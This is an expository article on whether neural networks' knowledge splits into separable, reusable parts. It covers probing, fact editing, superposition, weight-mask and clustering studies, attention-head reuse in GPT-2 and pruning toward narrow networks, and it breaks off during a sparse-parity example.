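# Can a neural network's knowledge be separated into reusable parts, and what do transfer learning and distillation move?

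## What would it mean for a network's knowledge to have separable parts?

Knowledge transfer between neural networks means reusing what one network learned in training, either in another network or in the same network on a new task. Engineers routinely rely on it because starting from an existing model usually takes far fewer resources than training a new one from scratch. A great deal could be transferred even if a network's knowledge had no separable parts, so the success of transfer does not settle whether such parts exist, although the name suggests that pieces of knowledge move from one model to another.

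### Weights, activations and ways to change a model

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, input units send their activation values to hidden units, each hidden unit computes its own value from what it receives, and the signal travels on until it reaches the output units. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that determines how strongly one unit excites or inhibits the next. Once training has ended, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations, the intermediate values the network computes, change with each input.

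A layer multiplies the incoming activations by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each entry (the bias) and usually applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the errors on a set of examples, without anyone assigning a role to any particular unit.

Fine-tuning takes a trained network and continues this training on a new task or dataset, which may change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the change by freezing the original weight matrix W0 and learning two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W0.

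W = W0 + (α/r)BA

If W0 has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n, with the rank r much smaller than m or n. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. *AILoRA* (2025) describes the usual starting point, with B all zeros and A random, so training begins from exactly the original network. *Randomized Asymmetric Chain of LoRA* (2024) describes the factor α/r as a step size scaled to the rank. After training, one can permanently add the scaled product BA to W0, so the model needs no extra computation to run.

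Distillation copies no weights at all. It trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", typically the teacher's full set of probabilities over possible answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, tried this on images of handwritten digits and withheld every 3 from the student's training data. The teacher's probabilities for the other digits still carried information about which of them looked somewhat like a 3. The student at first misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Once the experimenters had raised a single bias, the one governing how readily the student answered "3", it got 98.6% of them right. (They chose the size of that correction by performance on the test set, which flatters the figure a little.)

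### Behaviour, activations, parameters

What moved in that experiment depends on what one means by knowledge. Hinton and colleagues observed that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its learned parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a model could change form and keep the same knowledge. They preferred to define knowledge more abstractly, as the learned mapping from inputs to outputs. *Active Long Term Memory Networks* (2016) adds that many different parameter settings can produce the same mapping, so the association between parameters and knowledge is vague.

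One can look for parts at three levels. At the level of behaviour, a part is an ability that one can specify and test using only inputs and outputs, such as adding two numbers or translating from French. At the level of activations, it is a pattern or direction in the intermediate values that goes with some concept. At the level of parameters, it is a portion of the weights, such as the subset that a learned on-off mask keeps for one task. The main distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, is between behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box, and mechanistic study, which examines the activations and the parameters that produce them.

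A network's weights determine its activations on every input, and its activations determine its output. The output doesn't necessarily determine the activations or the weights. Even when two abilities are clearly distinct, such as adding and translating, a model may use the same weights for both.

### Four claims about a piece of knowledge

Someone who says that a model "contains" a piece of knowledge may mean any of the following:

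- one can read it off the activations;
- it sits in a particular place;
- one can remove it without damage elsewhere;
- one can move it into another model, where it still works.

Researchers and commentators often run these together, and evidence for one then passes as evidence for the next. The experiments pull them apart.

Reading information from a network usually means probing, which is training a simple classifier to predict some property from the network's activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, probed BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. A probe on the representation just before the word-prediction step could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then erased that information by training a linear classifier, deleting the direction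 it used, and repeating this until no such classifier could beat the guess. Word-prediction accuracy went from 94.00% to 94.21%, so the prediction step wasn't using the information the probe had found. Both scores are high because the model could see the words it was predicting in this test. Earlier layers may well have used the information, as the researchers suggest, so the result applies only to this one point in the network.

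Grammatical relations, such as whether a word is a subject or an object, gave a different result. A probe read them with 76.00% accuracy, and erasing them cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 7.05%. But the erasure deleted 738 directions, and deleting as many random directions cut accuracy to 12.31%, so the drop is weak evidence that the model depends on grammatical relations. When Elazar and colleagues restored the correct grammatical labels and retrained the output step, accuracy recovered only to 73.78%, so the erasure had also removed much other information. Broad parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) separated more cleanly. Erasing them reduced accuracy to 61.92%, while deleting as many random directions reduced it only to 89.65%, and restoring the labels raised it to 97.26%. How well a readable property separates from the rest seems to vary by property, even within one layer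 of one model.

Another problem is that locating a fact in a network may not show where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of the sentence until the model loses the answer, restores the undisturbed activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the right answer's probability recovers. They then overwrote the fact with a false one by slightly changing the weights of a single layer. If facts were stored where tracing located them, the edits should have worked best there. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the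 variance in success, and the tracing results explained another 0.1 percentage points.

A possible objection to these numbers is that average editing success exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report that the result held across other editing methods, metrics, models and datasets, and the near-uniform success is itself hard to reconcile with the idea that a fact is stored in one place. The experiment is old and tested overwriting, which is not quite the same as removal. Barez and colleagues still cite it to illustrate the gap between finding a mechanism and controlling the behaviour. They add that a component may account for little of how the model produces its output, even when removing or altering that component changes the output a great deal.

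Moving is the most demanding of the four because it also depends on the receiving model. According to Barez and colleagues, an intervention that steers one model may fail in another. They distinguish two possibilities for separately trained models: they might learn the same algorithms but encode them differently, or they might also share internal representations. The evidence is better for the first possibility. If models share only algorithms, a part taken from one will be put into another that encodes the same information differently.

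### Why single neurons make doubtful parts

Even before deep learning, researchers doubted that the individual unit, or neuron, was a separable part of a network's knowledge, although it is the obvious candidate. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted local representations, which use one unit for each entity, with distributed ones, which represent each entity as a pattern over many units and use each unit for many entities. In a distributed representation, every connection helps store many patterns, so we cannot point to the place where a given memory is stored.

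Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections leading out of the units active for "chimpanzee". If "gorilla" is a similar pattern over the same units, the network's expectations about gorillas shift too, without anyone adding a rule. This overlap is useful because it lets the network generalise, but it also makes a fact hard to remove cleanly. Cutting out the fact about chimpanzees would also damage what the network has learned about gorillas. Hinton and colleagues still expected networks to have modules, in an arrangement that was "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with different modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, and distributed patterns inside each.

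A newer hypothesis explains the overlap more exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a "feature" as a property of the input that a network represents, and "superposition" as representing more features than the network has dimensions. Only n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a network can represent more than n features with some interference between them. If features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, they seldom interfere because they are seldom active together.

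In their simplest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

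Removing one feature from the pentagon damages the other four, even when the cut exactly follows the unwanted feature's direction. If we turn the pentagon so that the first feature lies along the first axis, and then delete that axis, the first feature disappears. But the second moves from (0.31, 0.95) to (0, 0.95), and the third from (−0.81, 0.59) to (0, 0.59), so they now point the same way and differ only in strength. With thousands of dimensions and nearly perpendicular directions, the harm to any one neighbour would be far smaller, though there would be many more neighbours.

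If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have found many of them, but this does not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons, they point out, can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and the methods that extract interpretable features can do so where there is no superposition. Whatever causes them, polysemantic neurons are enough to make the case against treating individual neurons as the parts of a network's knowledge.

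### One function, many sets of weights

The function a network computes can reveal little about how the network is divided into parts, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show this. The example network is linear, with no ReLU, and outputs its two inputs unchanged. Hidden unit 1 carries the first input to the first output, which serves task A, and hidden unit 2 carries the second input to the second output, which serves task B. Both weight matrices are the identity, so the network is as modular as a network can be.

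Now take the matrix

R = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

which is its own inverse, so that applying it twice changes nothing. Insert it twice between the layers. Merge one copy into the weights before the hidden units and the other into the weights after them. The rewritten network gives the same output as the original on every possible input, but each hidden unit now carries an equal mixture of the two tasks. Ablation, the switching off of a unit, exposes the difference.

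| Input | Output, either network intact | Original network, hidden unit 1 off | Rewritten network, hidden unit 1 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), task A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0, 1), task B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

In the original network, the ablation removes task A and leaves task B unchanged. In the rewritten network, it halves the correct answer on each task and adds a spurious one to the other task's output. An experimenter who ablated units one at a time would report perfect modularity in the original and none in the rewritten network, even though the two networks behave identically.

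Transplanting a unit also fails, even though the two networks compute exactly the same function and the unit can be removed cleanly from the original. If we copy hidden unit 1 of the original, with its incoming and outgoing weights, over unit 1 of the rewritten network, the input (1, 0) produces (1.5, −0.5).

The rewritten network still has its parts. Task A now lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) in the hidden layer and task B along (1, −1). Deleting the (1, 1) direction, rather than a unit, removes task A and leaves task B intact, because the two directions are perpendicular, unlike those of the pentagon's corners. A part can therefore be separable without being confined to one unit. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to whole networks in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They suggest that the knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers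 and still correspond to a single vector in the space of all weights. One could then set that vector to zero without affecting inputs that do not use the fact.

It is hard to find the right directions without knowing the tasks beforehand. Here the overall function returns its input, and any pair of perpendicular axes would divide it equally well. Tasks A and B come from the experimenter's labels. R is not special either. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible matrix to a representation of this sort, undo it in the following weights, and get an identical model. Barez and colleagues say the same freedom exists in a transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a modern language model adds its output, because no operation there singles out particular axes.

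Far fewer such rewrites preserve the function of a network with ReLU layers. If we put a ReLU on the hidden units of the rewritten network and feed in (0, 1), the hidden values before the ReLU are about 0.71 and −0.71. The ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so the output is (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). Two standard changes do preserve the function of any ReLU network. One reorders the units of a layer, and the other multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither changes the effect of switching off a given unit.

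Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide has a region of weight settings where these are the only changes that preserve the function. In that region, the network's behaviour on all inputs determines its weights almost completely. They also constructed regions where other changes preserve the function even though no unit is superfluous, so this result does not extend to every network. Where it does hold, the result of ablating a unit is a fact about the function, but whether units or groups of units match tasks depends on training.

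## Do trained networks form modules and reuse them?

A module is a part of a network that performs an identifiable function and that researchers can study, remove or reuse with little effect on the rest. Ordinary training rewards correct answers, whether or not the network keeps its functions separate, but modules might still emerge because many tasks break down into steps. Some researchers look for modules by grouping neurons that have strong connections to one another. Others look for the weights that a particular task needs. Connections are easier to measure, but they reveal little about function.

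### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned trained image classifiers into graphs. Each neuron became a node, and the strength of the link between two neurons was the absolute value of the weight between them. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divided the neurons into k groups, X1 to Xk, aiming for a low "normalised cut":

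n-cut = W(X1, rest)/vol(X1) + … + W(Xk, rest)/vol(Xk)

W(X1, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave the first group, and vol(X1) is the total link strength of each neuron in the group, added together. Each term is therefore the share of a group's link strength that leaves the group, and n-cut divided by k is the average share.

A few large weights can produce groups by accident, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled copies. In one test, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, pruned 90% of the weights and divided the neurons into ten groups. On average, 71% of a group's link strength crossed its border, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, 67% crossed the border, and the average for the shuffled copies was again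 74%. All twenty of these networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their 320 shuffled copies.

Large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, were also more strongly grouped than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, was usually no more grouped than its shuffled copies unless training combined dropout with pruning. Many networks therefore do form groups, but the grouping is weak. If two thirds of the connection strength runs between groups, the groups are far from separate. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes similar networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

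Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one version, the two digits were the same, and the answer was that digit. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could benefit from reading each half separately and combining the results at the end. As predicted, the networks trained on sums were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cut was no lower than that of the networks trained on matching digits.

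### Why a cluster need not have a function

The n-cut depends only on the weights, not on the data, activations or output, so a low value cannot show that a cluster does anything identifiable. The n-cut can also differ between networks that compute the same function. In the two-unit network from the previous section, no connection runs between the parts for task A and task B, but in the rewritten version, half the connection strength runs between them. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit changes the strength of its connections, and therefore the n-cut, without changing the function.

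Several of the same researchers then tested whether the clusters do anything. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) switched off the neurons of one cluster in one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from switching off 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Clusters were among the most damaging groups more often than expected by chance. On average, though, switching off a cluster did not always do more damage than switching off a random group. On a scale where 1 means no difference from a random group, average damage was 1.205 in one large ImageNet network and 0.682 in a network trained on CIFAR-10.

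Hod and colleagues found almost no sign that clusters detect particular classes, such as cats or lorries. Removing such a detector should hurt some classes much more than others, but removing a cluster often spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing a random group of neurons did. A single artificial image could usually excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that neurons in a cluster respond to related features of the input. The method cannot identify what a cluster computes, and Hod and colleagues recommend using it to choose groups for closer study.

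A more direct test is to wire a network in two parts and see whether each part takes on its own function. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained networks with two halves of 100 neurons each. Each neuron was connected to all the others in its half, and the researchers set the fraction p of possible connections between the halves. Each half received one handwritten digit, and the network had to output either the first digit or the second, depending on whether the two had the same parity (both odd or both even). The halves needed to exchange only one bit of information, so each could have specialised in reading its own digit.

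Béna and Goodman measured the modularity of the wiring with a standard score, which for this design is

Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p)

and so cannot exceed 0.5. At Q = 0.35, only about 15% of the connections in the hidden layers run between the halves, a much sharper division than in the networks of Filan and colleagues. Yet the halves showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures of function, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections in place. The third measure rose earlier, though not by much until Q reached about 0.4. This is one small, artificial design, but it is enough to show that one cannot infer separate functions from moderately separate wiring.

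### How a weight mask works

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that grouping neurons into modules has another weakness. Two functions may use the same neurons but different weights, because a neuron can simply carry signals for both. The researchers therefore searched for modules among individual weights, starting from a function they had chosen in advance.

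Their tool is a weight mask, a learned choice of which frozen weights to keep and which to set to zero for a given task. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target task, such as only the addition problems from a set that also contains multiplication.
3. Give each weight an adjustable score l, initially high enough that the mask keeps the weight with probability 0.9.
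4. For each weight, draw a random value s between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher when l is higher, and keep the weight if s is above 0.5.
5. Run the masked network on the target task and adjust the scores to reduce its errors, with a penalty on high scores so that weights the task does not need drop out.
6. At the end, keep every weight whose probability of staying is above one half.

The random value in step 4 comes from a formula known as the Gumbel-sigmoid:

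s = σ((l − log(log U1 / log U2)) / τ)

U1 and U2 are random numbers between 0 and 1, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number into that range, and the temperature τ controls how sharply s moves towards 0 or 1. With this noise, the chance of keeping the weight is exactly σ(l). Training requires a gradient, a measure of how a small change in l would affect the errors, and an on-off switch does not provide one. Csordás and colleagues therefore use the on-off value to run the network and the gradient of the smooth s to update the scores. They keep the mask strictly on-off in the network itself because a mask that could shrink weights by varying amounts might create a new function from the old weights.

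A mask trained on task A identifies a set of weights that is sufficient for A. Inverting the mask removes those weights, which tests whether the rest of the network can do without them. If the inverted mask destroys performance on A but leaves task B intact, A's weights form a part that can be removed without harming B. The researchers point out that this test works only when the two tasks use entirely separate weights. If A and B shared an essential weight, inverting A's mask would break both.

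Csordás and colleagues used this tool to look for two properties of a modular solution. The first is specialisation, which means the network uses different weights for different functions. The second is reuse, which means it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function. Both properties come in degrees. A network could specialise without reusing anything, for instance by using separate weights for each multiplication in a calculation.

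### Addition, learned twice

Researchers tested specialisation by training networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, with an extra input to select the operation, so the design favoured shared weights. The masks marking the weights used for each operation still overlapped little in the hidden layers, and more in the layers next to the input and output. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and this difference alone keeps the overlap low.

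Under the wrong mask, the feedforward network, in which the signal passes once from input to output, tended to perform the operation the mask was for instead of the one it was instructed to perform. The LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps, tended to produce invalid answers, so its two operations seem to have been more entangled. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to specialise somewhat, but doubt that the separation is good enough to protect one operation while the network learns another.

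To test for reuse, they reversed the design, keeping the operation the same but giving each pair of numbers its own input and output units. The network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d modulo 100. The feedforward network handled one pair at a time, with the other inputs set to zero, because it could hardly run two sums through the same weights at once. A network that reused its knowledge would send both pairs through one adder in the middle, so removing the weights for one pair should ruin both sums.

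| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Removing the weights for one sum greatly reduced accuracy on that sum but not on the other, so the networks had learned addition twice. The feedforward network's remaining 20% accuracy on a + b is well above the 1% expected from guessing, so its mask had probably missed some weights that also help with that sum. The result varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The LSTM's two adders could be separated almost perfectly, even when it received one pair after the other and did not need to process both at once.

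The arithmetic tests suggest that weight sharing depends more on where data enters and leaves the network than on which operation it performs. The networks shared some weights between different operations that used the same inputs and outputs, but very few when they performed the same operation on different inputs and outputs.

The next experiment made reuse much easier. Csordás and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the MNIST digits, with a different fixed scrambling for each task. A network that had learned one task needed only a new first layer to undo the next scrambling, and could have reused all its other layers. For each new task, they gave the network a fresh first layer, froze the weights that earlier tasks used, and allowed it to use either those or unused ones. The tasks shared few weights as long as unused ones remained. The output layer, which has the least capacity, filled up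 first, and later tasks began to share its weights only after that.

The researchers also pushed the network towards sharing by starting each new mask with a probability of about 0.88 of including each weight already in use and 0.27 of including each unused one. The network then shared many weights in its later layers. A solution that reused weights was therefore possible, but training did not produce one without this push.

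### Rules, patterns and classes

Reuse matters partly because a network with a general procedure for "twice" should be able to apply it to any action. SCAN, a set of artificial commands, tests this by requiring a network to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". In one split of the data, "jump" appears only by itself in the training set, and its combinations with other words appear in the test set. Networks usually do badly on such splits. They may never have learned a general procedure, or they may have learned one and failed to connect it to the new word.

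To tell these explanations apart, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all kinds of commands, so that their weights could solve the whole problem. They then trained masks on only the restricted examples. These examples still contained enough information about every rule that a mask preserving general procedures should also have worked on the held-out combinations, but the masked networks performed much worse on them. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the action JUMP, which suggests that the network had learned to recognise particular situations that call for a jump. Similarly, masks trained on easy mathematics problems removed weights that harder problems of the same type needed.

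This evidence is weaker than the double-addition result. The penalty in mask training favors the solution that uses the fewest frozen weights, which may differ from the one the intact network uses. Masking could also leave a general procedure for "twice" intact and remove only its connection to "jump", because the restricted examples don't require that connection. The masks do show that different combinations depend on different weights, but not how much of the procedure itself those combinations share.

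In their last experiment, Csordás and colleagues studied image classifiers, which most people expect to share features heavily. They trained a mask on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, then tested the masked network on all ten. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only a little on the others, so each class depended on some weights that no other class needed. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. In networks trained on the same images, Hod and colleagues had found that clusters of neurons were not specific to classes. The two studies used different networks, but the weights specific to a class are probably scattered across the network instead of forming a cluster.

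Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network may learn the same operation twice because getting data to a shared module is hard. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, a network has to bring c and d to the adder in the same form as a and b, and then send each result to the right output. Some modular designs have special machinery for this routing. An ordinary network has only its weights, which also transform the data they carry, so it would have to find unusual weight settings that move data without changing it. Learning a second copy of the adder may be easier. The researchers did not isolate this explanation experimentally. The scrambled-digit results fit it only in part, because there the network could reach a solution with reuse after a modest intervention.

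### Can a mask create the part it reports?

A masked network's accuracy is not enough to show that training formed a module, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training. A layer with 1,000 weights allows 2^1000 different choices, or masks, and some of them may solve a task that the network never learned. Béna and Goodman note that binary masks can uncover high-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights. When they checked this for their own measure, masks worked substantially better on trained networks, so the results did depend partly on what the networks had learned.

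The worry affects some of the results above much more than others. A mask for a + b that scores 100% on a + b proves little, because its weights were selected for that task. The weights that remain after inverting the mask are stronger evidence, because they were not selected for c + d. If they still get 94% of those sums right, they must contain a working adder, and since they can hardly do a + b any more, the two tasks cannot share that adder. The exact sizes of the masks, including the ratio of 3.8 between multiplication and addition, are less certain, because a network may contain several sets of weights that suffice for a task, and the penalty determines which of them the mask keeps.

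In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied masks to larger networks and included random networks as a control. They argued that Csordás and colleagues had masked different portions of a dataset without looking for the steps of a solution, such as a general "repeat" operation in SCAN. Their own networks learned to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three images showed a shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke one of these conditions. A network might detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or learn the combination as a single template.

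Lepori and colleagues trained a mask for each condition, using a different masking algorithm that needs no random draws. If each condition had its own module, the weights kept for "inside" should do well on cases that depend on "inside" and badly on cases that depend on "touching". Removing those weights should have the opposite effect. They ran these tests on two image networks with three pairs of conditions, and on BERT-Small, a language model with four hidden layers, with pairs of grammatical properties such as whether a subject and its verb are singular or plural.

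The kept weights showed the expected difference in all 16 statistical tests on these networks. The difference was significant at the 5% level in only 8 of the 16 when those weights were removed, which is the more demanding test. In one image network, "touching" had its own small module, while the number of shapes seemed to depend on weights spread more widely. Three of the results, including the one for number in that network, did not differ significantly from what masks produced in an untrained network with random weights.

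The method was also biased towards finding modules. For each network and condition, the researchers tried 24 settings of the masking algorithm and, among those that solved the condition with at least 90% accuracy, chose the one under which removal looked most selective on a validation set. They also trained the networks without dropout, since dropout makes a network more robust to losing some of its weights. The results are therefore better evidence that networks can contain separable steps than of how separable those steps usually are. Pretraining on general text made the modules in BERT-Small more consistent, but pretraining on images had no such effect.

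*Break It Down* adds evidence that trained networks form specialised parts, but it does not settle whether they reuse them. Each network had a single task in which each condition occurred once, so it had no opportunity to use one detector for two purposes.

### Attention heads that serve two tasks

The clearest evidence for reuse comes from transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which copy information from selected earlier positions in a text to the current position. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as attention heads, that together produce one behaviour. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT2-Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*.

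In the first task, the model reads a text that introduces Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", and it should continue with "Matthew". In the second, the model sees one solved example, then a text that lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. The tasks have little in common linguistically, but both require the model to choose one item from a list and copy it.

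Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find each circuit. They ran the model on two texts that differed in a detail that changes the answer. They then inserted one head's output from the first run into the second and let the change reach only a chosen later component. If the model's preference for the right answer shifted a lot, they considered the head important. They started with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards to the heads that influence those.

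In the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" has occurred twice. "Inhibition" heads then lower the attention on the repeated name, and "mover" heads copy the remaining name. In the colour task, the model also detects a repetition (the pencil) and uses mover heads to copy the answer. Between these two steps, though, "content gatherer" heads carry information about which object the question concerns. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. When they blocked randomly chosen heads in the same layers, accuracy was 49.9%.

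The two circuits together contain 32 heads, and 25 of them, or 78%, belong to both. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues examined two further tasks, completing the end year of an event so that it comes after the start year and naming a country's capital. Only 17% to 25% of the components in these circuits were also used in the names or colours task. The overlap is about 7% to 10% when measured like the 78%, as a share of all the components in either circuit.

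So not every pair of tasks would show such high overlap, and it isn't typical either, because Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task for a strategy that looked similar to the one for names. They also concede that there is no settled way to measure how much two circuits overlap, since the result depends on the threshold for counting a head as part of a circuit. For this pair of tasks, they compared only attention heads and left out the feedforward layers, the other main component of a transformer.

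### What the repair experiment shows

It is easier to show that the two tasks share heads than to show that those heads work together in the same way on both. GPT2-Medium solved the name task perfectly but got only 49.6% of the colours right. The three inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. A fourth head, a "negative mover", lowers the score of whatever it attends to. When Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

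In this test, the experimenters supplied the crucial information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, unsurprisingly, since lowering the scores of two wrong answers out of three leaves the right one ahead. The inhibition heads are more informative because most of their effect passes through other components. On their own, they raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled, as the researchers expected from the circuit for names. The connection between inhibition and mover heads therefore seems to work on colours much as it does on names, even though the model uses it poorly on colours without intervention.

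One may object that these heads perform generic operations. Almost any text could require detecting a repetition or copying a word, so tasks can share these operations without sharing any knowledge about names or colours. The capitals task supports this objection. Four of the seven mover heads that deliver the answer in its circuit also served the names and colours tasks, but the earlier processing, which determines the relevant information about the country, relied mainly on feedforward layers outside the other two circuits.

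The objection limits what the result can show, but the reuse is still real. A general copying operation is a function, just as an adder is a general operation that a network could apply to many inputs. The small networks that Csordás and colleagues studied could have shared one adder across inputs but didn't.

Shared inputs and outputs may explain part of the difference. Csordás and colleagues found that whether tasks share weights depends mostly on whether they share inputs and outputs, and a language model reads and writes words through the same weights in every task. But this is also true for the years and the capitals, where overlap was low, so it can't be the whole explanation. Attention probably helps too. An attention head uses the same weights at every position in a text and selects where to copy from, so a transformer starts with some of the routing that an ordinary network would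 have to learn. Csordás and colleagues suggested attention as a possible remedy, but the transformer they trained on SCAN still needed separate weights for separate combinations, so attention doesn't guarantee reuse.

The two tasks unexpectedly shared fewer of their most important heads in a larger model. In GPT2-Large, five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output were the same for names and colours. In GPT2-XL, the largest model of the family, none were. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more paths through it, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads. They stress that the kinds of heads remained similar. Five of the top ten heads for names in GPT2-XL played the same role on the colour task, four as movers and one as a negative mover, although other heads mattered more on that task.

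This comparison was preliminary, because it ranked heads only by their direct effect and did not trace the full circuits. If it holds up, GPT2-XL resembles the double-addition networks more than GPT2-Medium does, because it has several components that do the same job and uses different ones for different tasks. The models are also old and small. Csordás and colleagues worked in 2020 with networks small enough to inspect weight by weight, and the GPT-2 models date from 2019 and have at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Three sizes of one family are too few to predict how much today's far larger models share components across tasks.

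## Can one skill be cut out of a network?

Cutting a skill out of a network can mean removing the skill and keeping everything else, or keeping the skill and discarding everything else. Both require distinguishing the weights the skill depends on from the rest. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to turn broad networks into narrow ones, which would be cheaper to run and might have fewer dangerous abilities. Other researchers report having already split networks into reusable pieces, but it is often unclear whether they found the pieces in the network or trained them afterwards.

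### Scoring what a skill needs

Pruning a network means permanently removing some of its components. In most of their experiments, Michaud and colleagues removed neurons, each with its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights. To decide which ones to remove, they gave each component g an ablation score:

s_g = |average of L(θ) − L(θ without g)|

Here θ is the set of all the network's weights and L is the loss, a measure of the network's error. The average is over examples of the skill they wanted to keep. They then removed components, starting with the lowest score, until the network reached the desired size. Because the score uses an absolute value, a neuron whose removal would greatly improve performance also scores high and stays.

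The exact score requires a new test of the network for every component, which takes too long in a large model. Michaud and colleagues therefore estimated it from the gradient of the loss:

ŝ_g = |sum of θ_i × ∂L/∂θ_i over the weights i in g|

One gradient calculation is enough to estimate the scores of all the components. The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its present rate as the weights shrink to zero, and it is more accurate for some components than for others. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, the logarithms of the estimated and exact scores correlated at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream.

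Both scores also measure each component separately. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one alone does little harm, so both get low scores and the method may remove both.

### A skill that networks learn only with others

Cutting would be unnecessary if one could train a narrow network on narrow data from the start. Michaud and colleagues tested whether this is possible with an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input has control bits, which select one or more subtasks, and task bits, which hold the data. Each subtask has its own small set of task bits, and the network must output the parity of all the task bits belonging to the selected subtasks.

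Suppose there are three subtasks, with three task bits each, and the task bits are 100 110 111.

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | 111 | 3 | 1 |
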